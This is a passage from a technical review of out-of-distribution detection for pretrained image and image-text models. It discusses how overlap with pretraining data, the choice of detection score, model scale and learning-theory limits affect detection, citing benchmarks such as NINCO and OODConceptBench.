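| ViT-Small, iBOT | No | 78.45% | 74.42% | 55.51% |
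| ViT-Small, DINO | No | 76.49% | 73.29% | 56.62% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | Yes | 73.77% | 73.88% | 79.98% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | No | 76.54% | 72.87% | 72.50% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | No | 76.33% | 73.28% | 71.67% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | No | 71.91% | 69.22% | 49.23% |

On CIFAR-10 outliers, the models trained with and without labels were within five points of each other. On ImageNet-30, the supervised ViT beat DINO by 33 points, and MoCo v2 did no better than chance. DINO was slightly more accurate than the supervised ViT on the familiar classes, so this is another exception to the rule that better classifiers detect outliers better.

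The difference also appears without the blurred CIFAR pictures. When Miyai and colleagues used Food-101, a collection of ordinary photographs of dishes, as the familiar data, the supervised ResNet-50 scored 93.57% against ImageNet-30, compared with 86.96% for BYOL and 68.66% for MoCo v2.

Better detectors didn't reliably close the gap either. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, replacing MSP with the energy score raised the supervised ResNet-50 from 79.98% to 90.36% but lowered MoCo v2 from 49.23% to 34.94%. DICE, which ignores the least useful connections in the last layer, brought SwAV to 96.70%, close to the supervised model's 98.67%, but MoCo v2 to only 63.65%.

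### Why would labels matter?

Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the outliers spread out in the embedding space. Supervised pretraining pushes all pictures of a class towards the same embedding, so acorns form a tight cluster away from the familiar classes. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't do this, so the acorns scatter, and some land among the embeddings that the probe confidently assigns to a familiar class.

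Suppose a network has pretrained on cats, trucks and acorns, and the task is to tell cats from trucks. The embedding has three numbers. If the network pretrained with labels, the numbers might stand for the three classes, so that acorns lie near (0, 0, 1). A linear probe could use 5 times the first number as the logit for "cat" and 5 times the second as the logit for "truck". An acorn then gets about 0 for both, so each class has a probability of about 50%, and MSP is close to its lowest possible value. If the network pretrained without labels, a brown, fuzzy-looking acorn might land at (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). Its logits are 4 and 0.5, so the probe gives "cat" a probability of 97%.

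A tight cluster isn't enough to make outliers detectable, because the whole cluster could land where the probe is confident. Supervised training probably helps because it also pushes the classes apart, which leaves the acorns about equally far from cats and trucks. Miyai and colleagues illustrate this explanation with a drawing but don't measure how the outliers are spread, so it is plausible but not demonstrated.

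The experiment also lacks a model pretrained without the outlier classes, so it compares pretraining methods and doesn't measure the effect of exposure to those classes. The closest thing to a control is a separate test on photographs that resemble ImageNet's but come from collections chosen to exclude its classes. The table shows AUROC with MSP for linear probes on ResNet-50, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

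| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 (met in pretraining) | Plants (not met) | Scenes (not met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.77% | 87.31% | 89.85% |
| BYOL | 86.02% | 83.63% | 88.40% |
| SwAV | 81.05% | 87.45% | 88.69% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.39% | 73.79% | 78.69% |

The supervised model scored 6 to 8 points higher on outlier classes that were in its pretraining data than on the others. SwAV and MoCo v2 scored lower on those classes, and BYOL showed no clear difference. This fits the idea that seeing outliers during pretraining helps detection when they are labeled and can hurt it when they aren't, but plants and scenes also differ from ImageNet-30 in other ways.

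### Does CLIP have the same weakness?

Miyai and colleagues also trained linear probes on CLIP's image network, assuming that the web images CLIP was trained on cover most things in ordinary photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and ImageNet-30 as the outliers, a supervised ViT-Base scored 93.42% on outlier detection, and CLIP with the same architecture scored 68.04%. OpenCLIP, an open version trained on about two billion image-text pairs, scored 73.54%. Both CLIP models classified CIFAR-100 images more accurately than the supervised model.

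CLIP also scored lower than the supervised model on the plants (71.66% compared with 84.78%), which weren't among the supervised model's training classes. The gap may therefore be a general weakness of linear probes on CLIP and have little to do with overlap. The result also doesn't apply directly to methods such as Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which don't use a probe.

### Comparing features directly

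Miyai and colleagues' remedy is to ignore the probe and compare embeddings. Their detector, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), scales every embedding to length one, finds the k-th closest familiar training picture to the new picture, and uses the distance between them:

S(x) = −‖z − zₖ‖

Here z is the new picture's embedding and zₖ is the embedding of its k-th nearest neighbour. A picture of an acorn can land on the "cat" side of the probe's boundary and still be far from every picture of a cat.

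On CIFAR-100 vs ImageNet-30, DINO improved from 56.62% to 100.00%, MoCo v2 from 49.23% to 100.00%, and CLIP's ViT-Base from 68.04% to 99.97%.

These scores are too high to reflect only differences between classes. The 13 outlier classes for CIFAR-100 include "digital clock", but "clock" is a CIFAR-100 class. If digital clocks make up a thirteenth of the outliers, a detector that accepts them as in-distribution can reach an AUROC of at most about 96%. kNN scored 100%, so it flagged the clocks too. It was probably responding to the difference between sharp photographs and blurred, enlarged ones.

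The other tests support this reading. When both sets are small pictures that have been enlarged, as in CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, kNN did worse than MSP for all four versions of ResNet-50 (81.55% against 88.31% for the supervised one). When both sets are ordinary photographs, kNN still helped the self-supervised models, but the gains were smaller. With Caltech-101's object photographs as the familiar data and 20 other ImageNet classes as the outliers, kNN raised MoCo v2 from 85.36% to 96.36% and DINO from 94.73% to 97.89%, while the supervised ViT stayed at about 98.6%.

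Since nobody knows in advance whether the pretraining data included a given outlier, Miyai and colleagues looked for a detector that works in both cases. ViM, which combines logits with embeddings, did best. Across the four versions of ResNet-50, it scored between 89.64% and 90.75% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, and 100.00% against ImageNet-30.

Fine-tuning the whole network also removed most of the problem. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and ImageNet-30 as the outliers, DINO's score rose from 80.00% with a linear probe to 99.13% with fine-tuning, close to the supervised ViT's 99.43%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning erases what the network learned about the outliers in pretraining. Another possibility is that it moves the familiar classes into tighter, better separated clusters, as Fort and colleagues' embedding plots show.

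### NINCO's classes inside and outside ImageNet-21k

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the effect of overlap differently. They checked which of the 64 outlier classes in NINCO, their hand-cleaned test set, overlap with ImageNet-21k, then reported results for each group. They give the group sizes as 9 and 55 without explicitly saying which is which. The best detector accepted 26.8% of the overlapping outliers, 31.7% of the others and 27.5% overall, so 55 classes must overlap and nine must not.

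So much overlap is surprising, because 35 of the classes come from Species, a collection that its creators built to avoid overlap with ImageNet-21k. At least 26 of those 35 must still overlap with ImageNet-21k. A species can be missing from ImageNet-21k's list of labels but belong to a broader class on it, as Galápagos fur seals belong to "fur seal".

The table shows the share of outliers accepted (FPR95, lower is better) by three models with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining.

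| Model | ImageNet-21k pretraining | MSP, 55 overlapping | MSP, 9 others | Mahalanobis, 55 overlapping | Mahalanobis, 9 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | No | 69.4% | 70.0% | 60.6% | 56.6% |
| ViT-Base | Yes | 51.1% | 56.5% | 26.8% | 31.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | No | 63.2% | 74.1% | 66.8% | 59.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Yes | 44.9% | 61.4% | 52.6% | 31.0% |
| BiT | No | 79.6% | 74.2% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
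| BiT | Yes | 67.5% | 69.7% | 51.5% | 40.9% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues report that most models and methods did better on the overlapping classes. With MSP, all nine models pretrained only on ImageNet-21k did better. But so did 11 of the 12 models with no pretraining, so the overlapping classes must be easier for other reasons. With the Mahalanobis distance, seven of the nine pretrained models did worse on the overlapping classes.

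It is fairer to compare how much pretraining improved detection of the outlier classes that ImageNet-21k contains with how much it improved detection of those it lacks. Seven models appear in versions with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. With MSP, pretraining lowered the average FPR95 by 13.9 points on the overlapping classes and 7.1 points on the others, and all seven models improved more on the overlapping classes. With the Mahalanobis distance, it lowered the average by 13.5 points on the overlapping classes and 21.2 points on the others, and six of the seven models improved more on the others. The exception was the ViT, which has the best results overall.

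Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps both groups about equally. This is reasonable for the average over detectors, but the opposite results for MSP and the Mahalanobis distance suggest that the choice of score matters. These differences are uncertain because the smaller group has only nine classes, so a 50-point change in one class shifts the group's average by more than five points.

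### Reconciling the two results

The two studies mostly agree once one accounts for the use of labels and the type of score. ImageNet-21k pretraining uses labels, and in both studies pretraining on labelled outliers made them easier to detect with MSP. In Miyai and colleagues' experiments, detection got worse in models that had pretrained without ImageNet's labels and kept their features frozen. The NINCO models were all fully trained or fine-tuned on the familiar classes, a setting where Miyai and colleagues also found little difference.

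Scores that use distances between embeddings depend less on whether the model was pretrained on the outlier. For the ViT, pretraining cut the Mahalanobis FPR95 from 56.6% to 31.7% on the nine outlier classes that ImageNet-21k lacks, so exposure to those classes can't explain the improvement. Fort and colleagues' result can't be split into seen and unseen outlier classes, because ImageNet-21k covers every CIFAR-10 class.

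Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a sign of the same effect with MSP. They compared 54 models with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD, drawn from other ImageNet-21k classes, as the outliers. AUROC generally rose with accuracy, but for the best ViT and ConvNeXt models, which were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, it jumped while accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to the outliers being in the pretraining data. Their comparison can't rule out that the broader pretraining improved the features in general, as it seems to have done on NINCO.

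If labelled pretraining works partly like outlier exposure, it should help most with outliers that resemble the pretraining classes. Another small experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates this. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "outlier" class made of cups and skyscrapers. With this class, the network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

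### Removing the outliers from pretraining

The cleanest test is to pretrain the same network twice, with and without the outlier classes. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) does this for a related task, sorting pictures of new classes into groups. A ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet did only marginally better on the new classes of an office-equipment dataset than one pretrained without the corresponding ImageNet classes. For "desk chair", for example, the researchers removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs.

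*OpenPatch* (2023) tests outlier detection itself, on 3D models of objects. Removing every class that matched or resembled the test classes from pretraining lowered performance slightly. In both experiments, removing the overlap also left less pretraining data, which could explain some or all of the drop. Both suggest that overlap has a small effect, but neither used web-scale pretraining or near outliers like CIFAR-10's.

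Overlap between the outliers and the task's own training data is a separate problem from overlap with the pretraining data, and it does much more damage. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the outliers, and reported an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than chance. The network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them to learn what familiar documents look like, so it correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

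A follow-up on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 separates the network's exposure to the outlier class from the detector's. Balachandran left the networks unchanged and removed the supposed outlier class only from the data used to fit the detector. The characteristic pattern of failure disappeared in all 20 cases. A detector can therefore flag a class that the network has learned well, labels included, but it fails when its fitting data includes that class.

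### Does it matter how often a concept appears?

Web-scale data contains some concepts millions of times and others hardly at all, so exposure is a matter of degree. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that image-text models handle a concept better the more often it appears in their pretraining data. The relationship is log-linear, so each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extends this to pictures that combine objects the model has never seen together. Both studies concern recognition, and Miyai and colleagues' results show that good recognition doesn't guarantee good detection.

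*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) finds that the source of CLIP's pretraining data matters more for outlier detection than its quantity. With MCM as the detection method, models trained on OpenAI's own collection detected outliers better than equally accurate models trained on LAION, a public web collection. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) finds, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did, that ImageNet-21k pretraining gives the strongest detectors on NINCO. It also finds that CLIP pretraining is often at best slightly better than training on ImageNet-1k alone. CLIP's data probably covers many more concepts than ImageNet-21k, so broad coverage without clean labels doesn't seem to be enough for strong detection.

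On NINCO, a large CLIP model given only the familiar class names accepted as familiar 68.9% of outliers from the 55 classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and 55.8% from the other nine. A smaller CLIP model accepted 82.6% and 62.8%. If the overlapping classes are also more common on the web, CLIP's greater exposure to them didn't make them easier to flag. This may be because common concepts fit the familiar names better, but differences in difficulty between the groups could also explain the result.

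Researchers could test this directly because LAION's captions are public. They could count how often each NINCO class appears in the captions, then check whether an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION mistakes common classes for in-distribution ones more or less often than rare classes. They would have to compare classes that are equally similar to the in-distribution classes, since a class that closely resembles one of those would be hard to detect however often it appeared in the captions.

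## Does scale shrink the problem or move the boundary?

Scale does both, depending on how an outlier is defined. If the familiar classes and the outliers stay fixed, larger pretrained models generally make fewer detection errors on near outliers. If an outlier is anything a given model can't recognise, scale has moved the boundary, much further for some kinds of concept than for others. Learning theory also shows that no realistic scale can provide a detection guarantee covering every possible outlier.

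### Three definitions of an outlier

The usual definition of an outlier is an input that belongs to none of the task's classes. Miller and colleagues apply this definition even to models trained on much of the internet.

An older definition counts an input as an outlier if it is unlike the training data, which for a pretrained model includes the pretraining data. This definition is hard to apply, since many developers don't publish their pretraining data. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, add that a model trained on captions has no fixed set of categories, so nobody can establish that a category is new to it.

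A third definition depends on what the model can do. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as an outlier for a model if the model doesn't match a picture of the concept to its name strongly enough.

The table applies the three definitions to a task with the classes dog, cat and horse.

| Picture | Off the task's list? | Outside the pretraining data? | Beyond what the model recognises? |
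|---|---|---|---|
| A wolf | Yes | No | No |
| A phone newer than the pretraining data | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A dog almost hidden under a blanket | No | No | Possibly |

A larger model can make wolves easier to detect, but it can't change whether they are on the list. Under the other two definitions, the boundary does move, because more pretraining data leaves fewer things outside that data and a better model recognises more concepts. People who say that scale solves the problem usually mean that it reduces detection errors under the first definition, while those who say that it moves the boundary usually have one of the other two in mind, so both can be right about the same model.

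### The case that scale shrinks the problem

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A task has a fixed list of familiar classes.
2. The outliers it will meet are fixed too.
3. Larger pretrained models separate those outliers from the familiar classes better.
4. Errors will therefore keep falling as models grow, until they hardly matter.

The first premise fits many real tasks, such as sorting a factory's products. The third premise is well supported for near outliers, since frozen DINOv3 features produced fewer ranking errors at each larger size. The conclusion also depends on the trend continuing, which results from three sizes can't establish.

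The second premise is the weakest. A benchmark has a fixed set of outliers, but users can show a deployed model anything. Progress on one set of outliers doesn't guarantee progress on another. For example, the same DINOv3 models made more errors on house numbers as their size increased. A detector can therefore nearly solve a benchmark and still fail on outliers that the benchmark leaves out.

### The case that scale moves the boundary

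The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. As models improve, people use them for wider tasks, with longer lists and finer distinctions.
2. New things keep appearing after developers have collected the pretraining data.
3. Rare concepts stay rare, because a larger collection from the web adds pictures of common concepts as well.
4. There will therefore always be inputs near the edge of what a model knows, wherever that edge lies.

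When CLIP was given only class names, lengthening the list of names lowered AUROC far more than using a larger model raised it. A user who gets a better model and therefore gives it a much longer list could easily end up with more errors.

The third premise is partly right. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of one concept and a million of another. With ten times as much data, it would have 1,000 and ten million, so the first concept would still be 10,000 times rarer. If performance rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase, as the log-linear relationship for image-text models implies, the performance gap between the two concepts stays the same. But performance on the common concept can't rise above 100%, so the gap should eventually close.

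A deeper problem is that the argument's premises about new and rare things concern recognition, while the task is detection. A detector can notice that a new phone isn't a dog, a cat or a horse without knowing what it is. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also helped a ViT flag the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21k lacks, at least with the Mahalanobis distance. So the boundary of recognition can keep moving without causing many detection errors, especially for far outliers. The argument is stronger for near outliers, where a detector may need to know the feature that distinguishes a new class from an old one.

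The first premise also depends on which tasks people choose. If they take on harder tasks because the old ones have become easy, the remaining errors are partly a sign of progress.

### Which concepts do newer models still miss?

Luo and colleagues built OODConceptBench to measure the boundary of recognition directly. It has 560 concept phrases, 80 in each of seven categories. They collected pictures through web search and image generation, then used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 to filter them in three steps:

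1. Remove pictures that closely match common ImageNet classes.
2. Remove pictures that closely match a set of rarer concepts derived from ImageNet-21k. The remaining 30,752 pictures form the full set.
3. From these, select the pictures whose similarity to their own concept phrase is below 0.3031. These 14,285 pictures form the hard subset.

They then tested 37 image-text models, setting a separate threshold for each using 2,000 ordinary pictures of digits, pets and everyday objects. They found each picture's highest similarity to any of the concept phrases and set the threshold so that about 5% of these values exceeded it. A model recognises a benchmark picture if the picture's similarity to its own phrase is above the threshold.

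The table shows the average share of pictures recognised, by the year of the model's release.

| Year | Models | Full set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5, all OpenAI's CLIP | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9, from two families | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16, from five families | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3, all DFN-CLIP | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4, all SigLIP 2 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that later models don't necessarily recognise more. The best model on the hard subset, EVA02-L/14, scored 59.6% and dates from 2023.

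Progress also varied a lot between categories. The next table compares the 2021 and 2025 models.

| Category | Full set, 2021 | Full set, 2025 | Hard subset, 2021 | Hard subset, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lagged | 30.4% | 54.2% | 12.7% | 43.8% |
| Synthetic or fictional | 74.3% | 94.1% | 37.4% | 86.0% |
| Cultural blind spots | 77.8% | 66.2% | 30.4% | 38.5% |
| Fine-grained or texture | 56.4% | 59.5% | 16.0% | 28.2% |
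| Environmental shift | 58.7% | 72.9% | 21.1% | 50.8% |
| Unusual viewpoint or scale | 60.3% | 69.8% | 24.2% | 57.2% |
| Text that conflicts with the picture | 74.8% | 84.2% | 32.5% | 62.8% |

The time-lagged category comes closest to testing concepts newer than the models. The 2021 models did worst on it and the 2025 models did much better, which would fit with newer training data moving the boundary to include newer concepts. But Luo and colleagues define the category only as concepts affected by change over time. They don't compare each concept's age with the date of each model's training data, so some concepts may be older than all the models.

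Recognition of fine-grained and cultural concepts improved least on the hard subset, and the 2025 models recognised fewer cultural concepts in the full set than the 2021 models did. This fits the idea that rare concepts lag behind, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often each concept appears in any model's pretraining data.

### What the yearly averages hide

The jump after 2021 comes partly from how Luo and colleagues selected the hard pictures. They used a ViT-B/32 model, and three of the five 2021 models are versions of it. The selected pictures had a similarity below 0.3031, and the model's recognition threshold is 0.2949, so it can recognise a hard picture only if the similarity falls in the narrow range between the two. It recognised 15.0%. The two 2021 models with a different architecture averaged 36.6%. Measured from that average, the gain by 2025 is about 16 points instead of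 30.

Release year is also a poor measure of scale. The four SigLIP 2 models that represent 2025 are all Base-size networks and differ mainly in image resolution. The 2023 average includes two weak models from the DataComp project, which scored 0.5% and 10.6%. Without them, the average would be 46.2%, still below the 2022 average.

Comparisons within a family look more favourable to scale. Of two DataComp models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture, the one from the project's largest training setting recognised 58.3% of the hard subset, and the one from the next largest recognised 42.4%. In the EVA family, recognition rose from 50.0% for the Base model to 59.6% for the Large, though the models may differ in ways other than size.

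The hard subset probably also contains mislabelled pictures. Luo and colleagues checked by hand for unusable files but left ordinary web-search errors to the filters. A picture that doesn't show its assigned concept tends to have low similarity to the phrase, and the third filter selects for low similarity. Web-search pictures make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the hard subset, which is consistent with mislabelling. If many labels are wrong, even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

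Finally, the benchmark measures recognition, not detection. Luo and colleagues also ran a more conventional detection test, using confidence to separate the benchmark pictures from photographs of pets. AUROC was 83.0% for the full set and 83.1% for the hard subset, so the hard subset was no harder to detect, although its pictures were much harder to recognise. Against CIFAR-100, AUROC was about 40%, worse than chance, because the benchmark pictures tended to get higher confidence than the CIFAR-100 pictures. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the test apparently used one fixed list of names instead of each familiar collection's own classes. The average confidence on the benchmark pictures is identical whichever collection they are compared with.

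### Everyday objects that models overlook

Lin and colleagues look for failures on common objects. Their images come from collections of everyday scenes and street views, with categories such as people, animals and vehicles. They count an object as an outlier if it has little to do with the image's main subject or appears in an unusual form.

To find such cases automatically, they score each object name against its picture with two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2. A model flags the pair if the score is below a threshold or if another category scores higher than the correct one. Pairs that only one model flags form an easier set of about 22,000 questions, and pairs that both flag a hard set of about 18,000.

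They then asked ten large vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, whether each picture contained the object. They also asked whether the object was absent, so a model that always says yes gets 50%. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Pairs not flagged | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
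| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.45% but cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary pairs to 78.13%. These are older models, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models available in late 2026.

The difficulty isn't specific to the two models that did the filtering, as different models seem to overlook similar things. When Lin and colleagues replaced one or both filtering models and filtered everyday pictures again, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 73.7% and 75.9%, and Gemini's stayed at about 67%.

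It is less clear that these objects are outliers. A half-hidden car belongs to a listed category, and all of these models have probably trained on many cars. It could be an outlier only under the third definition, and even then the failure may come from poor visibility rather than a missing concept. The benchmark is better evidence that large models still have gaps in perception than that they lack concepts.

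### Do chat models decline when they don't know?

A chat model could handle an outlier by saying that it doesn't know what the picture shows. *MMOOC* (2026) tests something close to this. It asks multimodal chat models questions that they can't properly answer, such as ones that assume something false about the picture, and scores how often a model refuses and whether its reason makes sense. It finds large differences between models and concludes that reliable refusal in open-ended conversation is "far from solved". Questions about uncertain spatial or physical details were the hardest for most models.

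A model can refuse a question without detecting a problem in the picture. Several models in *MMOOC* did well even when given the question without its picture. They may have relied on cues in the wording, or they may refuse readily in general.

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines how a model's refusal to answer the same unanswerable question, and the reason it gives, vary with its instructions, its later training and direct changes to its internal activations.

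Both studies use questions that can't be answered from the picture. Naming an unfamiliar object is a different problem, because the picture may show the object clearly while the model lacks the concept. A model could be good at refusing one kind of question and bad at refusing the other, so neither study settles whether chat models admit that they don't recognise something.

### Why tests built from failures stay hard

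Both OODConceptBench and the benchmark of Lin and colleagues use pictures chosen because an existing model handles them badly. These tests help find weaknesses, but we can't tell from their scores how common the weaknesses are.

Suppose a detector misses 2,000 of 100,000 outliers, and researchers make a test out of those 2,000. The detector scores 0% on the test, although it catches 98% of outliers overall. A better detector misses only 1,000 of the same 100,000, and 800 of these are in the test. It catches 99% of outliers overall but only 60% of those in the test. If researchers build a second test from its 1,000 misses, the better detector scores 0% on that one. They could repeat this for every new model and always find near-total failure, even as the true error rate approached zero.

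Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced an earlier case, ImageNet-O, in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. To build this set of 2,000 outliers, they removed the 1,000 standard classes from the larger ImageNet, kept pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes, and then chose clear examples by hand. They scored detectors by AUPR, on which a random detector would get about 16.7%. A ResNet-50 got 16.2%, slightly worse than chance.

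The failures carried over to models that were not used in the filtering. ResNet-152, a larger network of the same type, scored 18.0%, and a vision transformer trained only on the standard classes scored 24.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test "becomes trivial" for models trained on the larger ImageNet, because the outliers come from there. In their own results, though, pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k raised its score with MSP to only 21.86%.

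The best detector in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reached an AUROC of 95.8% on the test, so the test didn't stay hard for every later model. Filtering a test with one model makes it hard for that model and similar ones, but a sufficiently different or better-trained model can largely solve it. This supports the view that scale shrinks the problem, as long as the outliers stay fixed.

### What learning theory rules out

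*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes detection in theory when the outliers aren't fixed, extending the group's 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The learner sees only familiar examples and must then handle any outliers from a permitted range. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the learner's results approach the best that its type of detector can achieve, at a rate that holds across the whole range.

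With no restriction on the outliers, detection isn't learnable, because some outliers may look exactly like familiar inputs. Suppose 20% of dog pictures and 50% of wolf pictures fall into an ambiguous group, and a detector can separate all the rest. The right treatment of the ambiguous group depends on how common wolves are:

- If 10% of inputs are wolves, accepting the group gives 5% errors (0.1 × 50%), and rejecting it gives 18% (0.9 × 20%).
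- If 50% of inputs are wolves, accepting it gives 25% errors, and rejecting it gives 10%.

The dog pictures used for training are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine which choice is better. A similar problem arises with AUROC, even though it doesn't depend on how common outliers are. If the outliers are wolves, the most wolf-like dogs should get the lowest scores among the dogs, but if they are foxes, the most fox-like dogs should, so no ranking is best for both.

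Fang and colleagues also prove that ruling out overlap isn't enough for detectors of limited capacity, which include ordinary neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it isn't enough for any detector, because outliers could lie in the gaps between familiar examples, however many the learner has. If a share α of inputs are outliers, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). When 10% of inputs are outliers, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never flags anything.

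Greater scale can't remove this limit in practice. For AUROC, Fang and colleagues show that detection is unlearnable if the number of possible inputs is at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the detectors can fit. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. For the theorem not to apply, d would need more than 7,000 digits.

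These results concern guarantees against every possible outlier, including ones that would never occur, so they don't conflict with high scores on particular tests. Detection also becomes learnable under suitable restrictions. For example, if every outlier lies further than some known distance τ from all familiar inputs, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This is essentially nearest-neighbour detection. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

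Near outliers are the ones that may break this condition. Fang and colleagues say that near detection may be unlearnable and call its feasibility an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri give the partial answer that near detection is learnable if familiar inputs and outliers don't overlap and the density of either group changes smoothly, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change.

### Can pretraining supply the missing restriction?

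Pretraining doesn't limit which outliers a model encounters, but it can change how far they are from familiar data in the model's embeddings. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained network often separates outliers from familiar data, even though the theory allows them to be arbitrarily close. In the earlier example, representing boxiness moved the green car far from the turtles. On this reading, broad pretraining turns some near outliers into far ones, and a larger or better-trained model does so for more of them.

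This reading has two limits. First, a network gives identical pictures identical embeddings, so it can't separate a wolf from a dog if the pictures don't reveal the difference. Second, it can separate only outliers that differ in features it has learned and kept. For example, the best detector on NINCO missed nearly all the Galápagos fur seals, although its pretraining classes include fur seals.

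Third, the theorem requires knowing τ in advance, and a developer can't measure the distance to outliers that haven't appeared yet. The usual threshold depends only on familiar inputs, so it controls false alarms but doesn't limit the share of outliers the detector misses.
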